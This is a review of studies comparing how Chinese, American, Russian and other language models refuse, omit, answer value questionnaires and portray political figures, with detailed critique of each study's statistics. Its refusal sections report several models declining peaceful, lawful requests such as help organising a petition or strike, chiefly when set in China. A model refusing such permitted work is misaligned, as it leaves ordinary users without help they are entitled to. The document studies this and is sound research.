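2. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned the same item, such as an accusation of genocide, the researchers treated it as something that every model should mention.
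3. A model that left it out had committed an omission.

Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit the most. They also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, compared with about 2,800 for DeepSeek and Qwen. Some of the omissions may therefore be due to the answers being shorter.

The 80% rule creates a more serious problem for comparing countries. An item qualifies only if at least 12 of the 14 models mention it, so at most two models can be recorded as omitting it. If all three Chinese models left out the same accusation, at most 11 models would mention it, and the method would record no omission. It therefore misses every omission the three Chinese models share, and these would matter most for a claim about China. The sample is also very small. In English, the models agreed on at least one crime-related item for only nine of the 57 figures born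 in China, so one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. These data cannot show whether Chinese models omit more or less than others.

The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about figures born in China. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer. All the models received the same simple request and were of roughly the same generation, so differences in wording or model version are not an obvious explanation. Both models refused most often in Arabic, so language is not an obvious explanation either.

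Of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, but Wenxiaoyan did not. The Russian models and one version of Gemini also refused most often about figures from their own country or region, so the pattern is not unique to Chinese models.

Noels and colleagues label that version of Gemini "Gemini (UI)", for user interface, but they used it through the API, with the default safety filters switched on to imitate the app. They compared it with a Gemini model that had most filters switched off. The two were also different releases, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental model from November 2024, so the filters may not explain the whole difference in refusals. The blocked requests, which returned error messages, are better evidence of filtering.

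### The same request with different place names

Both studies compare one company's models with another's. Liu, Yu, Wu and Shi's *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* instead changes the subject of the request and compares each model's responses with one another.

The study used 72 requests, written as if from an "ordinary citizen", about 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or the rules for protest permits. Half were for help organising other people, for example in a strike, boycott or petition, and half were for help with solitary research or writing. Within each half, equal numbers supported and opposed the government's policy. Every organising request described the activity as peaceful and lawful.

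Each request had three versions, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The minimum-wage request, for example, concerned Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in the third. The researchers sent every version once to each model, in English:

| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign country | Refused, set in a fictional place |
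|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

All four Chinese models refused more often when the request was about China. DeepSeek refused 11.1% of requests with foreign settings and 90.3% of those set in China. The rate rose from 11.1% to 84.7% for Kimi K2.6, from 12.5% to 70.8% for Qwen3.8 Max and from 61.1% to 98.6% for Doubao. Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the setting was Chinese it declined and described how citizens may express opinions in accordance with the law.

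Subtracting a model's refusal rate for foreign settings from its rate for Chinese ones removes most of the errors in the common test. Both versions have the same sentence structure, language and model version, so *W*, *L* and *V* cancel out, as does the model's general tendency to refuse. A faulty refusal detector has little effect on the difference if it errs equally often on answers about Lyon and Wuhan. The detector seems to have been reliable. Two model judges coded the answers, and their final labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 (a kappa of 0.94). By the human coding, models refused 77.3% of the requests about China and 21.6% of those about foreign countries.

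The remaining term is *H*, for deployment. The same hosted filter applies when the city changes, but it may react to "Beijing" and ignore "Ottawa", and the researchers counted platform blocks as refusals. The result therefore describes the services people use, not necessarily the weights. The study also tested two small open-weight models, which together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about foreign countries. These figures are weak evidence about the weights of Chinese models, because one of the two models is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

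American models also refused more often when asked about China. Their refusals rose by 23 points, perhaps because organising a protest is riskier in China than in France. The same risk could explain part of the 62-point rise in Chinese models' refusals. Subtracting the American increase leaves 39 points.

It is less certain that those 39 points reflect a difference between the countries. The paper reports the setting's effect on each model only for the Chinese group. If the American increase was spread evenly over the four models, the actual split by country gives the largest difference of the 70 possible splits, and the one-sided *p*-value is 0.014. If a single American model accounted for the whole increase, that model would have refused about 92% of the requests about China, more than any Chinese model except Doubao, and the *p*-value would be 5/70, or 0.07.

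### Organising and criticising

Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together to act. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested whether models make the same distinction. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests for help acting alone. They refused to help organise supporters of the government 53.7% of the time, more often than they refused to help one person write against it (41.7%).

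This pattern is less consistent than the effect of the setting. It was strong in Doubao (49 points) and Qwen (42) but absent in DeepSeek, which refused solitary requests slightly more often. The American models also refused organising requests more, by 14.5 points. To check whether models refuse requests to organise crowds regardless of the topic, the researchers added 12 requests about harmless activities such as blood drives. For these requests, organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by 8 points, compared with 27 for political requests, but with only four models, a difference of that size could be chance (*p* = 0.26).

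A follow-up test makes it unlikely that the models failed to understand the requests. The researchers showed the four Chinese models the same items in Chinese and asked only whether each involved organising people, asking about each item twice in different words. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused in 61 of the 72 cases about political organising in China, but in only one of the 360 other political cases. Since labelling an item does not help anyone organise a protest, the subject itself seems to have triggered these refusals.

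### The experiment repeated in Chinese

The researchers then put the full set of requests to the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost unchanged, at about 29 points. But the gap between Chinese and foreign settings shrank by 42 points, to somewhere between 18 and 20. (The main text and the appendix of the paper imply slightly different figures.)

In Chinese, part of the gap appeared as vaguer answers instead of refusals. Answers the paper calls deflections rose from 2% of political answers in English to 23% in Chinese. The label is somewhat misleading, because these answers were hedged but gave some of the help requested. The coders had already counted answers that only pointed to official channels as refusals. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, because they were more common when the request concerned China.

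That is still only about half the gap in English. In Chinese, the models may have refused fewer requests about China or more requests about foreign countries, and the reported effects do not show which. The second could happen because a request in Chinese about Lyon may still seem to come from someone in China. The coding of the Chinese answers is also preliminary, because nobody has yet resolved the disagreements between the two model judges.

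The researchers did not give the Chinese-language requests to American models, so this part of the study cannot compare Chinese and American models in Chinese. The claim that Chinese models refuse selectively about China holds for the four services in English, but only in a narrower form in Chinese, where the difference in refusals between requests about China and other requests is much smaller and depends on how a reader classifies partial help.

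### Selective refusal and general caution

Other tests also find selective refusal about China, but not in every Chinese model or by every route. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests based on harmless claims and on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 points lower with the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), while Kimi K3's compliance was 64 points lower with the critical claims. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer, but the gap would still have been more than 36 points if the model had complied with all 55.

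*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. A copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not differ significantly on either set. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Naseh and colleagues that privately run copies of R1 also give censored answers, and it means that studies reporting results for R1 need to name the host.

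By contrast, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concluded that models refuse at similar rates whichever country a query concerns. But most of the models it discusses are American or French, and the Chinese one is Qwen 2.5 32B. Smaller Qwen models of that generation also rarely refused in Frank's tests, even where their answers followed the Chinese government's framing.

The size of the effect may also depend on whether the user asks a question or wants practical help. In Frank's wider screen of questions on sensitive subjects, Kimi K2 censored those about China only 9 points more often than matched questions about other places. The difference was 74 points for Kimi K2.6, which received requests for practical help. The newer release may be stricter, or Moonshot's models may be more willing to describe a protest than to help organise one.

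The evidence that Chinese models refuse more than American ones in general is much weaker. The gap Pan and Xu found nearly disappeared on less sensitive questions. The cross-origin comparison by Liu, Yu, Wu and Shi did not show that the Chinese models were especially strict about politics as a whole, and its result depended on which American models they included. Claude refused questions about European social attitudes far more often than DeepSeek did. The eight Chinese models in Spörer's test left fewer than one in a thousand ordinary financial questions unanswered. The claim therefore does not hold across all subjects. It holds for sensitive Chinese politics, but with large differences between companies and between releases, and the newest small Qwen models no longer refuse even there.

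None of these refusal rates measures a model's values. The Chinese models declined about half the requests to organise people in support of a government policy, but this doesn't show that they oppose the policy. Refusing to help its critics doesn't show that they support it either. High refusal rates also make values harder to measure by other means. BaiChuan refused 60% of Pan and Xu's questions, so if someone scored the opinions in its answers from 0 to 1, its true average across all the questions could lie anywhere in a range 0.6 wide.

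## Published comparisons by value survey

Studies of refusals usually find a gap between Chinese and American models, while questionnaire studies often find little or none. Both kinds of result need the same checks.

### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett and colleagues ran the most extensive of these comparisons. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 and the 19 World Values Survey items on how justifiable various acts are. They asked in both English and Chinese, and they told the model it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality. They repeated each combination 20 times, so each model received 6,600 questions. The human data came from 1,032 people for the moral questionnaire and 5,165 for the World Values Survey, about half Chinese and half American.

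Haslett's team chose these 19 of the survey's 290 items because they share one scale, and because the survey has no data from Chinese respondents for some of the others, including questions about security and political regimes. The study therefore covers private and social morals, and leaves out subjects on which Chinese regulation is most likely to affect a model.

To compare a model with a person, the researchers standardised each one's ratings by subtracting that respondent's average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity, which multiplies the two sets of ratings item by item, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two sets. The result is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here is an invented example with three items:

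| | Divorce | Casual sex | Corporal punishment | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 4 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| American respondent | 7 | 4 | 1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Chinese respondent | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0, −1.22, +1.22 |

With three items, the product of the two lengths is always 3. The model's similarity to the American is (1.5 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 1, even though the model rates every act as more justifiable than the American does. Its similarity to the Chinese respondent is (0 + 0 − 1.5)/3 = −0.5. After standardisation, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation, so it depends on which acts each respondent finds more or less justifiable, not on how strict the respondent is overall.

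In the real data, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. The difference was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, an interaction of 0.03 between the participants' nationality and the model's origin. On the moral questionnaire, the difference was about 0.175, and the model's origin had no significant effect on it (*p* > 0.7).

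Haslett's team then left out parts of each questionnaire to find the source of the difference. Removing the six statements about care reduced the difference on the moral questionnaire by about a third. The models and the Americans rated these statements highest, while the Chinese participants rated them about average. In the World Values Survey, the item on homosexuality contributed most, but removing it reduced the difference by only about a tenth. The Chinese models seemed slightly more permissive on that item than the American ones.

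The researchers suggest that training models to be harmless may explain the high ratings for care. This fits the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), which found that language models generally avoid harm and favour fairness. The review also warns that such results need not reflect stable moral beliefs.

### How well the result holds up

Three American models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Ernie 4.5) each refused at least one World Values Survey item on all 20 runs, so the main analysis of that survey covers only 15 models. Giving the models personas allowed three more to be included, and the pattern was the same, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-4 were still missing. The claim that all 20 models lean American therefore rests on 18 models for this survey. The exclusion rule also keeps a model even if it answered an item only once in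 20 attempts.

All the models received one wording of each item and had to reply with only a number. The wording of particular items could make every model look more American. Standardising does not remove any such effect, and the study has no variant wordings from which to estimate its size. In Libovický's tests, a small Qwen model seemed closer to Americans or to Chinese people depending on how the researcher elicited its answers.

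The main analysis compares the models' answers in Chinese with those of Chinese people, and the models' answers in English with those of Americans. This could have mixed the effects of nationality and language, but the American lean persists in the full design, where every model is asked in both languages. The researchers do not state in the methods section how they accessed each model. The models range from GPT-4 and Yi-34B, both from 2023, to Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, so the gap between models of different national origin includes any effect of model age.

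The standard errors matter more for the small effect of origin than for the general lean towards Americans, which appears in every model analysed. Counting every pairing of a person with a model gives about 77,000 observations for the World Values Survey, but these come from only eight Chinese and seven American models. With each model treated as one observation, an interaction of 0.03 would be significant only if the lean had a standard deviation of less than about 0.03 among models from the same country.

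On the moral questionnaire, the Chinese participants' average ratings resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese people. This can happen if Chinese participants disagree more with each other than Americans do. The same disagreement can make a model seem closer to Americans even when it matches both national averages equally well. Suppose that a model's ratings correlate at 0.8 with both national averages, that individual Americans correlate at 0.6 with their own average, and that individual Chinese people correlate at 0.3 with theirs. If people's departures from their national average are unrelated to the model's ratings, the model's expected similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to an American and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to a Chinese person.

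Haslett and colleagues checked whether disagreement among the Chinese participants could explain the models' American lean. It may explain part of the lean but not all of it, because the lean was much stronger in each of the 20 models than in the Chinese average. The World Values Survey does not have this problem, since its Chinese average resembled individual Chinese people more than individual Americans, as one would expect.

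A model can also match the average American without combining opinions as Americans do. Libovický measured how strongly answers to each pair of questions correlate, across people in a country and across repeated runs of a model, and then compared the distances between these patterns. Distances between the human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. A Mistral model came closest to the American averages when it reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled, but its pattern was 1.62 away from the American one.

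The study supports the claim that Chinese models answer more like Americans only for how these models ranked 19 acts when they replied with numbers alone and, less securely, for the moral questionnaire. It also shows that origin had little effect on the models' average similarity to the two populations, but it does not show that Chinese and American models have the same values.

### Collectivist and individualist models

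Liu, Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about country of origin in an earlier study, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024). They found that Chinese models leaned towards collectivism and American ones towards individualism. They tested ChatGLM2-6B and Ernie-Bot-turbo from China and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro from the United States, all in Chinese, and gave the same scenarios to 30 Chinese university students.

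The study used 472 scenarios, most of them written by GPT-3.5, each with two options. In one, a divorced mother who needs money for her sick child's treatment can enter a sham marriage or look for a legal way to pay. The researchers linked each option to moral principles such as honesty or family love, and asked the models to rate how firm each choice was from 1 to 3. They used the choices to rank the principles for each model. Ernie ranked public safety and social order highly, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini gave more weight to respecting individual wishes.

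The models differed in more than their country:

| | ChatGLM2 | Ernie | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices with the lowest firmness score | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same choice in three repeated rounds | 56% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| Negative moral words judged immoral | 74% | 69% | 85% | 93% |

The researchers dropped choices with the lowest firmness score before calculating the rankings. This removed 43% of ChatGLM2's choices and none of the other models', which is a differential error. ChatGLM2's remaining choices were also noisy. It made the same choice in all three rounds only 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Its indecision may reflect its small size (6 billion parameters) more than the Chinese tradition of moderation that the researchers suggest as a cause. Ernie also gave its choices lower firmness scores than the American models gave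 theirs, but it was the most consistent of the four models.

The comparison with the students does not clearly support a national difference either. GPT-3.5 and Gemini made the choices most like the students', while ChatGLM2 had the most similar ranking of principles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the less firm choices may have caused this inconsistency. With two models from each country, there are only six ways to assign the country labels, so even the clearest possible gap has a one-sided *p*-value of 1/6. These results therefore do not support the claim that Chinese models are collectivist and American ones individualist.

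### German party positions

*Large Means Left* compared seven open-weight models with German political parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online questionnaire that helps voters find parties that share their views. The models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to its 38 statements in both German and English. The researchers calculated each model's agreement with five parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and used the results to place it on a scale from the far left (−100%) to the far right (+100%).

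All the models were left of centre. The average distance from the centre was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion. Newer Llama models were about 3 percentage points further left than older ones of the same size, and changing the language shifted a model's position by 3.5 points on average. The study concludes that size, release date and language influence a model's position but that origin does not.

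The conclusion about origin depends on a single pair of models, which the study chose because they are similar in size and age. One is the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, and the other is s1, a reasoning model that the study classes as American. On average, s1 was 1.8 points further left. The figures for each language, recalculated from the study's table of agreement with the parties, show a less simple result:

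| Distance left of centre | In German | In English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (classed as American) | 13.0% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| R1 32B (Chinese) | 15.0% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| s1 minus R1 | −2.0 | +5.6 | +1.8 |

(The table seems to misprint one value, 65.79, as 62.79 in three places. Correcting it reproduces the published gap of 1.8 points.)

The Chinese model was further left than the American model in German, but the American model was further left in English. The average gap is small because these two larger gaps partly cancel. Neutral answers may have contributed, since s1 gave 21 of them in German and none in English.

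R1 32B and s1 also share a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs to make R1 32B. Comparing them shows the effects of different further training on one Chinese model, but provides little evidence about models that companies in the two countries built separately. The comparison therefore does not support the claim that origin does not matter, although a larger sample might.

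### Choices in international crises

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tested how models would advise governments. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country disputes a border treaty, and the model must advise it to accept the treaty or send troops into the area. Filling in different countries' names turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions.

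Two reviewers read each scenario and removed wording that might favour one answer. This probably made the questions fairer, but it doesn't show how much different phrasing would change the answers. Outsiders cannot measure this because the research team has withheld most of the scenarios to prevent developers from training models on them.

CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude, and links this to a tendency in "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2". But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave advice similar to that of the two Chinese models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* lists Claude, GPT, Llama 70B and Mistral as the more restrained models, which puts Meta's two models in different groups.

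If the eight models split into four hawkish and four restrained ones regardless of origin, both Chinese models would be in the hawkish group by chance 21% of the time (6 of 28 possible pairs). DeepSeek did not stand out on intervention, cooperation or alliances. All eight models advised more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia, so that does not distinguish Chinese models from American ones.

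The tested version of DeepSeek-V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude in this set of scenarios. The broader claim that Chinese models are more hawkish does not hold, because some American models gave the same kind of advice.

### Hofstede's cultural dimensions

Several studies use a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures with six scores: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, masculinity (roughly, a preference for competition and achievement), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the questionnaire's 24 questions to two DeepSeek and four GPT models, in two languages and with a Chinese, an American or no national persona. Each model answered the questionnaire 20 times per condition, using only numbers.

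The researchers added up the differences between a model's six scores and those of each country, so a lower total means a closer match. They call a total of up to 90 a strong alignment and one of up to 120 a soft alignment. These are the results without a national persona:

| Model | Distance to US / China, asked in English | Distance to US / China, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 |
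| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 |
| GPT-4 | 192 / 128 | 185 / 228 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when prompted in Chinese and told that they came from China. In the table, only GPT-4 in English and GPT-4.1 in Chinese were closer to China, and both are American models.

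These distances depend heavily on the scoring. The formula for acceptance of unequal power, for example, is

35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*

where each *m* is the average answer to one question, from 1 to 5, and *C* is a constant. A change of one step in a model's average answer to question 7, on the importance of being consulted by one's boss, moves the score by 35 points. A small effect of wording could therefore turn a strong alignment into a weak one. Luther and Brown did change the wording, asking how happy "the average person" is, for example, instead of the respondent. A model may have answered with a guess about other people.

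A more basic problem comes from the constant that researchers use to move scores into a range from 0 to 100, as *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also does. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre the models' scores on about 50, so adding another model to the study could change every distance. By the national scores they used, a model with exactly 50 on all six dimensions would also be closer to the United States (109 points, which counts as a soft alignment) than to China (159 points). Part of the American lean may therefore come from the scoring.

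The constants do not affect differences between models. When prompted in English without a national persona, both DeepSeek models scored higher on individualism than all four GPT models, the opposite of what their origin would suggest. But each country is represented by only one company, so this result cannot support a general claim about either country's models. The claim that DeepSeek's models align with American culture does not hold as stated. The results support the narrower claim that, on this questionnaire, DeepSeek's models were no closer to China's scores than OpenAI's models were.

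*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) suggests that a model's values also depend on the company that developed it. It measured the same six dimensions with statements on social and cultural issues. Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values on all six, while DeepSeek resembled the United States in its low acceptance of unequal power and scored highest on indulgence of all the models tested. The comparison prompted each model in its "native" language, so any gap between the Chinese and American models also includes the effect of language. Language does not confound the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek, provided that both answered in Chinese.

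### How secure is a finding of no difference?

Random answers make models look more similar than they are. If a share *q* of every model's ratings is random, with the same average for all models, a true gap of *d* between two countries' models appears as (1 − *q*)*d*. With half of the ratings random, a gap of 0.6 points shrinks to 0.3, and a small study might miss it. Repeating the questions does not correct this, because the random ratings still count toward each model's average.

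Requiring models to answer with only a number can also hide differences between them. In Libovický's tests with greedy decoding, the large difference between Llama and Qwen appeared only when the models reasoned before answering.

Similarity to people is also an indirect measure of similarity between models. If two models each correlate at 0.6 with the average American, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, because they may agree with Americans about different things. Researchers who want to know whether Chinese and American models share values should therefore compare the models' answers with each other, item by item, as well as with human data.

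They also need to show that the remaining uncertainty is small. Suppose the American lean that Haslett and colleagues measured on the World Values Survey varies between models from the same country with a standard deviation of 0.10. With eight Chinese and seven American models, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of origin would run from about −0.08 to +0.14. That interval includes both zero and an effect nearly half as large as the lean of 0.30.

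Telling a model that it is Chinese or American should change its answers, so this instruction can help test whether a method is sensitive enough to detect differences in values. In this study, a matching persona raised the similarity to people of that nationality by only 0.038 on the World Values Survey and 0.014 on the moral questionnaire. A matching country of origin had a much smaller effect, raising it by 0.008 and 0.004. Since even the direct instruction had little effect, either the models' answers are hard to change or the measure is too insensitive to detect moderate differences in values. The similarity scores alone are not enough to determine which.

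## Published comparisons of how models portray people and events

Questionnaires make a model choose from a list of options, a format that users rarely ask for. Some researchers instead let the model write freely about a politician or an event, but they then need a judge, usually another language model, to score how favourable or misleading the text is.

### Nearly 4,000 political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models this way in November and December 2024. Some of the team also worked on Noels and colleagues' study of refusals.

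| Origin | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini (experimental version), GPT-4o, Grok 1.5, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 | Developers' services; an outside host for Llama |
| China | Baichuan 2, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen 2.5, Wenxiaoyan | Local copy of Baichuan; an outside host for Qwen; developers' services for the others |
| Russia | GigaChat, Vikhr, YandexGPT | Local copy of Vikhr; developers' services for the others |
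| France and Germany | Mistral Large, Mixtral, Teuken | Local copy of Teuken; developer's service for the others |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Jais, Silma | Local copies |
| Israel | Jamba | Developer's service |

The researchers chose 3,991 people of political relevance, including politicians, soldiers, activists and economists. All of them were born after 1850 and have a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Each model received questions in the languages it supports, and each rating took three steps:

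1. The researchers asked, for example, "Tell me about Edward Snowden", and gave no further instructions.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, presented it as something that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. They converted the answer to a number from 0 to 1.

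The researchers chose the prompt's wording in two rounds of testing. They changed one part at a time, tried each version on 200 people and kept the one with the fewest invalid answers. The main results still rest on one wording per language, so they don't show whether the models would rank differently with another wording.

To find patterns, the researchers used GPT-4 to tag each person based on their English Wikipedia summary, with a list of 61 tags such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. They then averaged each model's scores by tag. Nobody systematically checked the tags. Every model's scores are grouped by the same tags, so a wrong tag does not directly favour either country's models, but it can mislead readers about which political views a model portrays favourably.

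### How a judge's leanings create a gap

Because each model rated its own text, its score reflects both how favourably it wrote and how favourably it interprets what it reads. In this invented example, an American and a Chinese model each describe the same dissident, and each rates both descriptions:

| Description written by | Rating by the American model | Rating by the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
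| American model | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chinese model | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Each judge gives the two texts the same score, so neither text is more favourable. But if each model rates only its own text, the American model gets 0.70 and the Chinese one 0.50, and the study reports a gap of −0.20 that comes entirely from the judging. This could happen if one model rated a sentence about the dissident's prison term as sympathetic and the other rated it as damning.

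Buyl and colleagues decided against using a single judge for all the texts because its own ideology could have biased the results unpredictably. Having every model rate every text would have helped to separate the writing from the judging, but they considered this too expensive and too complicated to analyse. Each model's scores therefore depend on both its writing and its judging, and may differ from the impression a human reader would get from its text.

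With a single judge, the error takes another form. If the judge overrates the Chinese models' texts by *b*₁ on average and the American models' texts by *b*₂, then

observed gap = true gap + *b*₁ − *b*₂

As with the other errors, only a difference between *b*₁ and *b*₂ matters. A judge that treats official slogans as praise wherever they appear creates a gap if one country's models use more slogans. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to hide a real difference, this bias can create a false one.

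Researchers can test whether a judge model's leanings explain a gap between models' scores by having one judge model from each country score the same texts without knowing which model wrote them. If the gap has the same sign and a similar size with both judges, their leanings probably do not explain it. Human readers from both countries should also score a sample, in case the two judges share a leaning.

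### Descriptions that dropped out

GPT-4o compared each description with the Wikipedia summary in the same language. It rejected refusals and texts that were clearly about someone else, such as Baichuan's account of Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist who worked with dogs. This removed 14.3% of the 307,307 responses. Of the rest, 0.4% had no usable rating. GigaChat, for example, changed the subject when given the rating question about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The researchers also dropped a person from a language if fewer than half the models had a valid response in it. These filters left 84% of the responses.

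The missing responses are probably not random, since DeepSeek, Qwen and the Russian models refused most often when asked about figures from their own countries in the study by Noels and colleagues. When Buyl and colleagues compared two groups of models on one person, they required only one valid score from each group. The Chinese average for a dissident may therefore be the score of the only Chinese model that described him. If the models that refused would have described him more harshly, leaving them out makes Chinese models look milder than they are.

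### Regions and languages

The regional averages show several differences:

- Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and peace, and relatively critical of those associated with nationalisation and Marxism.
- Chinese models were particularly critical of people who oppose the Chinese government.
- Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with anti-imperialism, nationalisation and Marxism. Somewhat contradictorily, they favoured both supporters and critics of the United States.
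- The two Arab models differed most from the rest. They were relatively negative about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and relatively positive about those associated with centralised government or corruption.

These positions are relative because the researchers subtracted the average over all regions from each region's score for each tag. One unusual region therefore shifts the others. If the Arab models scored human rights advocates at 0.4 and the models from the other three regions all scored them at 0.7, the average would be 0.625. The Arab models would then appear at −0.225 and each of the other regions at +0.075.

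A more serious problem is that the regional averages mix languages in different proportions. According to the paper's list of supported languages, Chinese accounts for about a third of the model-language combinations for Chinese models, but only about a ninth for Western ones. These shares are approximate because the list gives 68 combinations and the paper counts 77. If asking in Chinese lowered every model's score for dissidents by 0.20, the Chinese models' average would be about 0.04 lower than the Western models' (0.20 × (1/3 − 1/9)), even with no effect of origin. For the Russian and Arab models, the home language makes up half of the combinations, so the distortion could be nearly twice as large.

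Language strongly affected the answers. Buyl and colleagues reduced the 61 tag averages to a chart with two axes. The main axis, which accounts for 55% of the variation, separates answers in English, French and Spanish from those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Taken together, models from all regions were more favourable to China's supporters and much more negative about its critics when asked in Chinese.

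Readers of such results can easily confuse the effects of language and origin. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured figures associated with free-market economics. But the paper lists that preference among the effects of asking in Arabic, whichever country the model comes from.

The paper's most striking comparison is between Chinese models asked in Chinese and American models asked in English, so it fully combines the effects of model origin and prompt language. Most of the people the American group rated much more favourably were Hong Kong opposition politicians or Chinese human rights activists, while most of those the Chinese group rated much more favourably were Soviet, North Korean, Russian or Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration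 of the combined effect.

They conclude that a model's region of origin matters in addition to the language of the prompt, but they don't report the gap between regions within a single language. Their responses are public, so other researchers could calculate it. The conclusion may well be right, since DeepSeek and GPT-4o differed sharply when Waight and colleagues questioned both in Chinese.

The result for Arab models is unlikely to be chance, since the two Arab models are the most extreme on the main axis of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 models. But these two models, Jais and Silma, also differ from most of the others in size, at 30 and 9 billion parameters, and in having half their responses in Arabic. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's origin from the effects of its size and response language.

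The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that in late 2024 models from different regions portrayed political figures differently when asked in the languages they support. The published averages don't show how much of the difference comes from origin alone. One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

The study also did not investigate causes. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts how an already trained model answers, and says the language of the prompt amplifies the bias. If so, companies could produce different portrayals even from the same training text.

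### Differences between companies in one country

Buyl and colleagues held the language constant when they compared models from the same country. Among the American models, all asked in English, Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Claude and GPT-4o resembled Grok, while the Llama models resembled Gemini.

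Each of these results compares one company's models with all the other American ones, so an outlier affects every company's result. If Gemini scored 0.10 higher than five other models that all had the same score, each of the five would appear 0.02 below "the rest", because the rest includes Gemini. Some of Grok's apparent conservatism may therefore reflect how progressive Gemini is.

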